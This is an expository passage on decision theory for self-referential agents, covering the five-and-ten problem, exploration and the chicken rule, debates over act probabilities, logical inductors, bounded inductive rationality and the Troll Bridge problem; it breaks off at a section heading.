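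Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often does not help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about that 95%. And if the agent would take an act only because of a hardware fault, the value it gives the act will include the effects of the fault. In their example, an agent nearly always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would have many other bad consequences. So it expects going right to turn out badly, which is a poor reason for always going left.

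The same thing can happen with the self-destruction offer. Suppose that the agent almost always accepts, would decline only if its circuits were damaged, and expects damaged circuits to lower its utility by 200. Then the conditional expected utility of declining is −200, so the agent accepts and gets −99. Its probabilities may be correct, because declining would be evidence that its circuits were damaged, but choosing to decline would not damage them.

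A different proposal is to make the agent's choice truly random to a small degree. A reader with the username Gurkenglas suggested this under *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by Demski (writing as abramdemski) and Garrabrant. The agent chooses a mixture of acts in which each act has a probability of at least some small ε. It assumes that its expected utility is a linear function of the mixture, searches for a proof of what that function is, and picks the best mixture. For the self-destruction offer, a spurious proof would now have to show that accepting contributes −99 and declining −1,000. Let ε be 0.01:

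1. Suppose that the agent finds such a proof. It accepts with a probability of 0.99 and declines with a probability of 0.01.
2. According to the proof, its expected utility is 0.99 × (−99) + 0.01 × (−1,000), or −108.01.
3. But declining really gives 0, so its expected utility is 0.99 × (−99), or −98.01.
4. The statement is therefore false. Finding a proof of it does not make it true, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

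The loop breaks because the agent sometimes declines, so a claim about what happens if it declines can no longer be true merely because the agent never declines.

Garrabrant answered that this is exploration, not just uncertainty, meaning that the agent actually takes each act from time to time. An agent that was uncertain without ever acting randomly would have no justification for its uncertainty. Exploration can be dangerous because some acts are irreversible. An agent that accepts each offer of self-destruction with probability 0.01 has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 offers. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* raises the same objection for any agent that makes many decisions.

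Gurkenglas replied that ε could be infinitesimal, which means positive but smaller than any positive real number. The agent would then never take the bad act, and ε would only prevent division by zero. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent an endless series of private random bits, telling it to explore only if all of them are 0, and promising that the bits affect nothing else in the world. Because of that promise, the agent can change its act while everything else stays the same, which is how causal decision theory evaluates acts. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that can't see the bits makes the same forecast whatever they are. When the bits make the agent take both boxes, it gets $1,000 more than it would by taking one, so it learns to take both.

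abramdemski and Garrabrant's readers also saw a dispute about whether expected utility really is linear. Garrabrant's counterexample was a game in which the agent and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of choosing heads, but not the actual choice. It picks heads if p is below one half and tails otherwise. The agent's chance of winning is p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so it rises to one half and then falls. Gurkenglas suggested counting each value of p as a separate act and mixing those, which leads to the best choice, p = ½. Garrabrant objected that the agent must first know where it may assume linearity, and that this requires knowing how its choice affects the prediction. Counterfactuals were supposed to supply exactly that knowledge.

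Garrabrant's last example adds a twin with the same source code. Each twin chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the $10. Since the twins act alike, the agent can prove that its expected payoff is 5 + 5p. If it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, it gets a second payoff function, 5 − 5p. Garrabrant supposes that an agent that finds two conflicting payoff functions takes the $5, and its twin does the same. So if the agent can prove that its twin takes the $5, the twin does take it. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that its twin takes the $5, so both take it.

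Gurkenglas replied that neither twin can prove this, because each has its own random bits and might do something else. This reply doesn't seem to be enough, because if each twin could prove that the other takes the $5 with probability 1 − ε, each would do best by taking the $5 as often as it can, which would make the statement true. Randomness breaks the loop when the agent's occasional acts reveal the real payoff. Here they do not, because taking the $10 alone really does pay nothing. Garrabrant himself suggested that the agent act against its conflicting proofs, much as in the chicken rule, and he thought that an agent with such a rule would hardly need the rest of the proposal.

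Another approach adds randomness to the agent's beliefs instead of its acts. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes a device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including questions about programs that use the device. If an act has a probability of zero, an ordinary device of this kind could give any answer about it. The post therefore allows only answers that are limits of cases in which everything has a positive probability. This rules out the bad solution to the self-destruction offer, in which the agent always accepts because the device gives declining a low value. If declining has even the slightest chance, its value becomes 0 and the agent should decline, so no nearby case supports always accepting.

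The post proves that suitable answers always exist, and that with any of them the agent takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. It handles more than two acts by splitting the agent into a chain of two-act agents, but according to a later correction, this sometimes fails. The post also doesn't settle whether the agent could fail on a problem like Troll Bridge. The method works for the two bills because the device is accurate, so the $10 has its correct value whenever the probability of taking it is positive, and the limit is correct too. With the evil probability function, act 1 has a value of 1 however small its probability is, so the limit is also 1.

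## Should an agent have probabilities for its own choices?

Conditional expected utility requires the agent to give each act a positive probability. Some philosophers object that an agent should give its acts no probabilities while it is still choosing among them. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, other people can put odds on your choice, and so can you before you start deliberating. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, uses the example of choosing between red and white wine. In the morning you may think you will probably order the red, but on Levi's view you should have no such probability while you are deciding at dinner.

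### The case against act probabilities

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent doesn't use probabilities for its own acts when deciding among them. To choose, an agent needs to know what each act would lead to and how much it likes those results. It then takes the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may".

Spohn also argued that nobody could measure these probabilities. The usual way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to find the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose we offer the agent in the self-destruction offer one of two bets that it will accept:

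- The first bet costs 1 and pays 50 if the agent accepts, which is odds of 49 to 1. Betting and accepting would give −99 + 49 = −50. Declining without a bet gives 0, so the agent refuses the bet.
- The second bet costs 50 and pays 200, which is odds of only 3 to 1. Betting and accepting would give −99 + 150 = 51, so the agent takes the bet and accepts.

The agent turns down the better odds and takes the worse ones. We can infer from its behavior that a gain of 150 outweighs a loss of 99, but not how likely it thought it was to accept.

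Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, takes this further. Consider a bet that pays 1 if the agent declines. At any price below 1, the agent does best by buying the bet and declining, so it will pay anything up to 1. If that price measures the agent's probability of declining, the agent is certain that it will decline. Accepting is then no longer a possibility for it, so it has nothing left to choose. Principles of choice are supposed to rule out some of the open options, so they have no use when only one option is open.

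Levi defends a weak thesis, that an agent must treat each of its options as a serious possibility while it is choosing, and a strong thesis, that it should give none of them a probability. He doesn't claim that act probabilities are contradictory. An agent may have them if it never uses them to set bets or compute expected utilities, but in that case he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon".

### Replies from Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce

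Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that a bet can't measure a probability if offering the bet changes that probability. Probabilities and betting odds can therefore differ. Hájek gives the example of being almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight, though if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. This seems a good answer to the argument from measurement, but it does not show that act probabilities are useful.

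Hájek also rejects Levi's step to certainty. A rational agent can doubt that it will act rationally. Even if it is sure it will take the best act, it may not have worked out which act that is. An agent that saw all the consequences of its beliefs at once would know which act is best, but it would not need to deliberate. And someone who is certain they won't order the white wine is still able to order it.

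He adds that an agent without probabilities for its own choices would also lack probabilities for some other events. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife being worried. Nor can he have one for the choice of a twin who he believes will choose as he does. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are ordinary. A detective thinking through new evidence has given up her old opinion and not yet formed a new one, which affects her other opinions that depend on it.

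James Joyce's 2002 reply, quoted at length in Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), gives act probabilities a role in deliberation. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. But he holds that an agent controls an act only if it believes that deciding on the act will bring it about, and that making a decision partly consists in becoming certain of what one has decided. The agent's belief about what it will decide is self-fulfilling, and its growing confidence that it will decide on an act is itself evidence that it will. It can therefore set aside any other evidence about what it is likely to do. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts.

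Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words, since the other side uses "intention" for what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief. Both sides agree that an agent doesn't make a choice by gathering evidence about what it will choose. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) makes the same distinction, between asking whether you will lose and asking whether to lose. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view he rejects and the best argument for it.

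### What evidential decision theory needs

Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory computes P(U = u | a) by dividing by P(a), so it needs act probabilities. If Levi's strong thesis is right, this version fails. One can save most of the theory by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Frank Ramsey held in 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p, and Hájek also prefers basic conditional probabilities. An agent could then value accepting at −99 and declining at 0 without giving either act a probability. This approach also avoids undefined values when an act has probability zero, but it doesn't determine which conditional probabilities the agent should have.

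Act probabilities can also come in by another route. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, and let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The probability that the predictor forecast one box is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If the agent thinks that this forecast has a probability of 0.5, then p must be 0.5 too. An agent with no value for p cannot have a probability for the forecast either. Levi accepts this and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the problem seems to be an ordinary choice involving two boxes.

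### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory doesn't divide by P(a), but it can still depend on act probabilities. The standard example, by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is Death in Damascus. You must go to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death is already waiting in the city he predicted you would choose. His predictions are extremely reliable, but your choice can't move him. *Decision and foreknowledge* (Gallow 2022) gives survival a utility of 1 and death 0, and treats the predictions as perfect.

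By the causal calculation, going to Aleppo saves you if Death is in Damascus, and he is there if you are going to Damascus. The utility of Aleppo therefore equals the probability that you will go to Damascus, and vice versa. Suppose that you think there is a 20% chance that you will go to Aleppo:

| | Utility of Aleppo | Utility of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Supposing you have chosen Aleppo | 0 | 1 |
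| Supposing you have chosen Damascus | 1 | 0 |

Aleppo looks much better until you choose it, and then Damascus looks much better. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility when you suppose that you have chosen it, so neither choice is ratifiable. Evidential decision theory avoids this instability by giving both cities a utility of 0, because you expect to meet Death in whichever one you choose.

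Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, discusses a remedy by Harper. If you toss a fair coin and Death is equally likely to be in either city, going to either city has a utility of one half, and so does tossing the coin, so the toss is ratifiable. Weirich objects that you may be unable to randomize, or may face a heavy penalty for doing so, in which case Harper's rule recommends nothing.

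Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a different answer. The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are correct evaluations for someone with those beliefs, but you shouldn't act on them yet. Seeing that Aleppo looks better is evidence that you will go there, and therefore evidence about where Death is. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an act's new probability is its old probability times its utility, divided by your average expected utility. Here the average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the new probability of Aleppo is 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.32 = 0.5. Both cities now have a utility of one half and the process stops. Joyce holds that you may then go to either. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), he accepts that you may rationally choose an act you know you will regret.

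This gives act probabilities the role that Spohn said they lacked, but it is not always clear what they should be. Joyce considers a case by Andy Egan. Shooting a king is worth 10 if you hit him and −10 if you miss, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people miss but also makes them bolder, so 70% of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of the others. You have a 30% chance of having it, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so once you suppose you have chosen to shoot, shooting is worth −5. Deliberation stops when you think you have a 50% chance of having the lesion. If you hold fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, your probability of shooting is then 40%. If you instead hold fixed how likely those who shoot and those who don't are to have the lesion, it is 60%. Joyce leans toward the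 first approach but has no principled argument against the second.

Some problems have more than one ratifiable act. In one that Weirich takes from Skyrms, a predictor sets the payoffs as follows:

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | 1 | 0 |
| Takes B | 0 | 2 |

Both acts are ratifiable, and B pays more if the predictor is reliable. But if the agent is 80% sure that it will take A, the causal utilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for B, so it takes A and gets 1. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the worse option and its beliefs turn out to be correct. Here, though, its low estimate for B is not spurious, because B would have paid 0 after a forecast of A.

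Ratifiability does not protect an agent whose estimates are spurious. If an agent believes that it would lose 1,000 by declining the self-destruction offer, and still believes this when it supposes that it has accepted, then accepting is ratifiable.

### Knowing in advance what one will do

Gallow examines agents who have foreknowledge, meaning knowledge about the future that future events cause. The knowledge comes from an oracle, who reports what will happen much as a witness reports what has happened. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1.

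Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory has the zero-probability problem here. If you are certain that the oracle is right, taking the $100 has no defined value, but its value is $100 if you have even the slightest doubt.

In causal decision theory, you evaluate an option by what would happen if you took it. If you took the $100, you would have $100, so Gallow thinks you should take it. If you take the $1 anyway, you knew that you would, but you still chose irrationally. He compares this to knowing that you will sleep through an important meeting, which is no excuse for staying in bed. You can know that you will do something without it being inevitable. If you had taken the $100, it would have been false that you would take the $1, so you would not have known it. You therefore shouldn't rely on that knowledge when deciding.

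A theory by Reuben Stern does hold foreknowledge fixed, and Gallow uses a similar case against it. Suppose the oracle says only that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold this fixed while imagining that you take the $1, you still imagine ending up $100 richer. The two options then look equally good, so the theory permits you to take the $1. As with Drescher's agent, you misjudge the value of an alternative by relying on a fact that depends on your choice.

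Foreknowledge of a result can also make causal advice depend on act probabilities. A pauper is about to go into battle and can spend their savings on armor, which raises the chance of survival from 10% to 90%. The oracle says that the pauper will survive. Gallow gives survival a utility of 10, and keeping the savings a further 1. Let c be the probability that the pauper buys the armor:

- If the pauper is in fact going to buy it, buying is worth 10. Going without would have been worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.
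- If the pauper is in fact not going to buy it, they survive without it, which is worth 11. Buying would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Buying therefore has a causal utility of 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c, and not buying has 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c. Buying is better if c is above one fifth and worse if it is below. Under evidential decision theory, buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11, because the pauper survives either way, so the theory always recommends not buying. Gallow thinks causal decision theory is right about what each choice would achieve, because a pauper who buys the armor would probably have died without it. But he considers it a fault that the theory's recommendation depends on what the agent expects to do.

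### Levi's view and the chicken rule

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that one cannot always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent does not choose at random. A simple example is an agent that does the opposite of whatever it hears predicted. Similarly, an agent that follows the chicken rule takes any act that it proves it will not take.

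The rule and Levi's weak thesis both keep an agent from ruling out an option before comparing it with the others. Both still allow outsiders to predict the choice. Someone who reasons in a stronger theory than the agent's can prove what a chicken-playing agent will do, just as a friend can be sure which wine you will order.

But Levi's thesis is about what it is rational to believe, so an agent can still form the belief it forbids. The chicken rule is a line in a program, and it works whether or not the agent's beliefs are rational. If the agent's theory is sound, the rule ensures that no proof of the forbidden kind exists. Levi's restriction also ends once the agent has decided, whereas the agent's theory never contains such a proof, even after the agent acts.

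The strong thesis forbids all act probabilities, while the chicken rule is only about proofs and would let an agent be 99% sure that it will decline. The weak thesis lets an act have probability zero, because Levi allows an option with probability zero to be a serious possibility, as when a fair coin lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses. An agent can therefore satisfy the weak thesis and still have no defined value for an act, if it computes that value by dividing by the act's probability.

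## Can an agent learn the value of acts it never performs?

An agent that cannot prove how much utility each act would yield has to learn this from experience, and it only experiences the acts it takes. To see whether this misleads the agent, we need a precise account of how probabilities for mathematical sentences, including sentences about the agent's own act, should improve over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives such an account in the form of a market.

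### A market in mathematical sentences

A logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language and revises its prices each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slower process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

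Traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders. A trader must be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. Once the theorem is proved, each new share brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so the trader's gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

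Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can compute such prices for any process that publishes theorems. Each day, their algorithm considers more traders, combines them into one large trader, and looks for prices at which that trader would not trade. Such prices exist because orders must vary continuously with prices. For example, the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents" is true at any lower price, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, but one whose orders change gradually has a price very close to 50 cents at which it does not trade.

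Several guarantees follow from the rule against exploitation:

- The price of each sentence settles down. Otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high.
- In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem has a price of 1.
- If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by then.
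- If no efficient method can predict which sentences in a list are true, their prices approach the frequency of true ones. For example, "the nth digit of pi is a 7" gets a price near 10% for large n, assuming that distant digits of pi are hard to predict.
- If the market learns early enough how previous sentences in a list turned out, its average error on the list goes to zero.

These guarantees hold in the long run, but they give no useful limit on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and note that it does not make decisions.

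### How the market keeps a false price for the $10

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* adds a simple decision rule to a logical inductor. A different agent chooses between the $5 and the $10 each day. The $5 has utility 0.5 and the $10 has utility 1. The agent on day n uses the inductor's prices that day to compute the conditional expected utility of each act. It takes the $5 if that has the higher value, and otherwise the $10. The post describes a logical inductor with which the agents settle on the $5, although one would hope that they eventually learn to take the $10.

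The construction relies on conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition is false. Traders can build them from ordinary shares. To bet at price q that the utility will be 1 if the agent takes the $10, a trader buys one share in "the agent takes the $10 and the utility is 1" and sells q shares in "the agent takes the $10". If the agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless. If it takes the $10, the trader gains 1 − q if the utility is 1 and loses q otherwise. The package costs nothing when q is the conditional probability.

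The false value then maintains itself:

1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the $5 leads to a utility of 0.5 and the $10 to a utility of 0. The other traders have too little money to change these values much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
3. The bets about the $5 were correct. The bets about the $10 are void.
4. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same the next day.

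Another trader might correctly bet that the $10 is worth 1. But its contracts are void too, so it never makes the money needed to move the price. Since no trader profits from the error, the market still counts as a logical inductor.

The price of the theorem "if the agent takes the $10, the utility is 1" also approaches 1. This doesn't help, because the price of "the agent takes the $10" approaches 0. As with the agent that gave declining a probability of one in a million, nearly all of that small probability can be assigned to the wrong payoff. The guarantee about average error doesn't help either, because the market gives "the agent takes the $10 and the utility is 0" a price near 0, and that sentence is false.

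The post proves only that some logical inductors behave this way. A reader asked whether the rich trader represents the real difficulty, and Sam Eisenstat replied that the behavior of inductors is hard to analyze exactly, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. Eisenstat also described a repair for this example, which is to make the prices exactly consistent with propositional logic and give everything already proved a price of 1. The same defense worked against the evil probability function, but in both cases it fails when the agent cannot prove the payoffs in time, which is the case inductors are meant for.

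The same reader proposed funding extra traders before each decision, so that the market always gives every act a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat answered that a misleading trader loses money only if the act happens, so giving the act a positive probability is not enough.

### What exploration adds

The post therefore considers an agent that takes any act whose probability falls below ε. This resembles the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any act it proves it will not take.

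The market cannot keep the price of "the agent takes the $10" below ε, because the agent would then take the $10 and every share bought below ε would pay $1. The price stays close to the threshold, as with the sentence about its own price. The agent takes the $10 in about a fraction ε of the rounds, and no efficient trader can predict which ones.

In those rounds, the contracts about the $10 pay out. The misleading trader loses some of its finite money each time, while traders that value the $10 correctly gain. Eventually the $10 has a value near 1, and the agent takes the $5 only to explore. Strictly, the theorem shows only that the share of rounds in which the agent takes the $5 keeps returning to about ε or less. If ε is 0.01, an agent that takes the $5 in exactly 1% of rounds averages $9.95.

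The exploration rule has the obvious drawback that the agent sometimes takes terrible acts, as in the repeated offers of self-destruction. *Two Major Obstacles* considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an act either because it looks best or because the rule requires it, and the results may differ. These two ways of choosing take different amounts of computing time, and one may be easier to predict than the other. In Troll Bridge, the payoff depends on which of the two led to the act.

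Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. At first both cooperate. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't predict this and still cooperates, so the agent scores higher. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too. Both end up worse off, although the agent's observations were accurate.

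### The evidential and causal versions

The two simplest agents of this kind both explore, but they evaluate acts differently when they aren't exploring. The evidential agent uses the expected utility given that it takes the act. The causal agent uses the expected utility given that it takes the act while exploring. Because the agent explores at unpredictable times, conditioning on exploration is supposed to remove any correlation between the act and its circumstances, as a randomized trial would.

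Evidential decision theory usually recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But suppose that the predictor relies on the same logical inductor as the agent. Let p be today's price of "the agent takes one box", and suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. We can prove that the evidential agent comes to take both boxes whenever it isn't exploring:

1. The agent can look up p before choosing, and a logical inductor learns what its own prices are.
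2. Because of exploration, the agent keeps taking each act from time to time. Its expectations for both acts therefore become accurate: $1,000,000 × p for one box, and $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 for both.
3. The second figure is higher whatever p is. Once the remaining errors are small enough, the agent always takes both boxes unless it is exploring.

The price p then falls to about the rate at which the agent explores by taking one box, so the opaque box is nearly always empty.

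The forecast here depends only on p, which the agent already knows, so the act gives no further evidence about the forecast. If the predictor instead knows the act itself, even when the agent is exploring, the million is there exactly when the agent takes one box. Both the evidential and the causal agent then learn to take one box.

*Two Major Obstacles* reaches the same conclusion with the two bills. Besides the bill, the agent receives 100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. With ε at 0.01, an agent that nearly always took the $5 would typically get about 5 + 99 = 104. But whenever it explored, it would find that taking the $10 paid 5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and typically gets about 10 + 1 = 11.

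The causal agent can fail in the opposite direction. In XOR Blackmail, there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 1. A blackmailer who can predict both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter demanding 0.5 exactly when either there is no disaster and the agent would pay, or there is a disaster and the agent would refuse. Paying never prevents a disaster, so causal decision theory is supposed to recommend refusing.

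| Policy | No disaster (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when a letter comes | Letter comes, costs 0.5 | No letter, costs 1 | 0.505 |
| Refuse when a letter comes | No letter, costs nothing | Letter comes, costs 1 | 0.01 |

The agent evaluates its acts after the letter has arrived. There is always a disaster when it explores by refusing and never one when it explores by paying, because otherwise the blackmailer would not have written. So the agent learns to expect a loss of 0.5 from paying and 1 from refusing, and it pays. The correlation between refusing and disaster would disappear if the blackmailer could not predict the agent's exploration, but this blackmailer can.

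The evidential and causal agents are much alike, because if an agent takes an act only when it explores, then "given that it takes the act" and "given that it takes the act while exploring" describe the same rounds. When the utility depends only on the act and every act has a different utility, as in the five-and-ten problem, both agents learn to take the best act except when exploring. They may also agree in a wider class of problems, where the payoff can depend on the agent's act probabilities, but this is a conjecture.

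The second obstacle in the post's title remains even when the agent learns the right value for every act. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then takes either a $5 or a $10 bill. A powerful predictor, which hasn't seen the coin, estimates the probability that the agent takes the $5 after tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent also receives $100 times that probability. The best plan is to take the $10 after heads and the $5 after tails, for an average of ($110 + $5) / 2 = $57.50. But after tails, the agent gets $5 more by taking the $10, and after heads it can no longer affect what it would have done after tails. It learns to take the $10 both times, for an average of $10. An updateless agent would choose the whole plan before seeing the coin, but Garrabrant knew of no way to combine this with a logical inductor, which has no fixed starting beliefs to return to.

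### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops the requirement that an agent have a value for every act. Its agent faces a series of decision problems with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent chooses an act and estimates the reward it will get. The theory does not cover the rewards of other acts.

The agent considers a large class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an act and promises a reward. To count as rational, the agent must meet two conditions:

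- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. The agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often by doing what it recommends, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

Consider the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" for the two bills, with utilities of 0.5 and 1 as before. Taking the $10 yields 1 whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, so the agent can never gain grounds to reject it. The second condition therefore allows the agent's estimate to be below 1 in only finitely many rounds. The first condition then requires the agent's average reward to approach 1, which is possible only if the share of rounds in which it takes the $10 approaches 100%.

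This keeps the false low value from causing bad choices indefinitely. Some hypotheses may still predict a reward of 0 for taking the $10, but the agent need not act on them. In the logical inductor's market, a trader with the correct value for the $10 could not profit from it, because its bets were void. Here, the agent tests hypotheses that predict more than it expects by taking the acts they recommend, and so learns whether the predictions are true.

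The general theorem is that if some option guarantees a reward in each round, and the agent can efficiently identify the option and the guaranteed amount, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guarantee. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to the agent. For example, if a bet pays 1 when a distant binary digit of pi is 1, an agent that cannot predict such digits learns to value the bet at one half.

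To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different act, and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

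The tests can be as harmful as exploration. We can scale the self-destruction offer so that a utility of −99 becomes a reward of 0 and a utility of 1 becomes a reward of 1. Declining is then worth 0.99. The hypothesis "accept and get 1" always predicts a higher reward than that, so the agent must accept infinitely often, though less and less frequently. In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over a million rounds, all hypotheses together receive about 24, enough for about 24 failed tests if each uses up 1. An agent that explored at a fixed rate of 1% would accept about 10,000 times. But the theory assumes there is always another round, which is false if the agent really destroys itself.

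The theory also covers problems in which the environment predicts the agent. In one example, the first option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent could not know both rewards before choosing and still take the better option, because the option it does not take always has the higher reward. A rational agent in the sense of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take the first option almost always. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it takes one box, since doing so guarantees the million dollars. When two such agents play a game, they can settle close to any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee on its own. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theory does not determine which outcome they reach.

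Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor instead, but rejected it because of the problem with untaken acts. Randomizing would help, but they don't think rationality should require it. They also object to the usual standard for agents that randomize, which is to minimize regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward another choice would have given. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4. An agent that minimizes regret always takes the second, which leaves no regret but gives only 1/4, the lowest possible reward.

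The agent's estimates need not be consistent with one another in the way a logical inductor's prices are, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one could add this requirement. Their agent also considers only the current reward, not how its choice affects later problems. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a related auction for tasks with many steps. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects both the reward and the next winner's bid, so it has a reason to leave behind a state that others will bid highly for. In this model, however, the results depend on the state of the world and the act, and no predictor examines the agent's program.

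Logical induction is also still used as a theory of belief. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one way for a program to estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent is to cooperate before the program can prove anything about the opponent's code. Untaken acts pose a less direct problem there, because the program will see what its opponent does whichever act it chooses.

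## Can a self-fulfilling argument defeat a probabilistic agent too?

In the five-and-ten problem, a probabilistic agent values both bills correctly if it is certain of the payoffs and gives each act a positive probability. In the Troll Bridge problem, such an agent finds a valid proof that a good act has a bad payoff, and so becomes certain of the bad payoff whatever its initial probabilities.

The agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge has a utility of 10, and staying off it has a utility of 0. A troll under the bridge knows the agent's source code and blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". What counts as dumb depends on the decision theory being tested, and supporters of that theory should agree that the reason is bad.

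Sam Eisenstat found the results. Abram Demski wrote them up in the post *Troll Bridge*, which tentatively credits the story of the troll to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

### The proof-based agent refuses to cross

For an agent that relies on proofs in PA, the clearest dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The world is then this program:

```
def world():
    if agent() == cross:
        return -10 if PA is inconsistent else 10
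    return 0
```

The agent takes the act with the highest provable utility. In effect, it follows three rules:

1. If PA proves "cross → U = 10", cross.
2. If PA proves "cross → U = 0", cross.
3. Otherwise, stay.

Let X be the sentence "cross → U = −10". PA can reason about the agent as follows:

1. Suppose that X has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives 10 or that it gives 0. Either figure conflicts with the −10 in X, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
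3. A false statement implies anything, so PA also proves "cross → U = 10". By the third provability condition, PA proves that this proof exists. It follows from the agent's first rule that PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So if X has a proof, X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

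If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that crossing gives 10 or 0, because steps 2 to 4 would then produce a contradiction, and so the agent stays.

Demski's version of the proof assumes that the agent crosses and applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. Removing that assumption before applying the theorem, as in step 5, fixes the problem.

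### Where the problem came from

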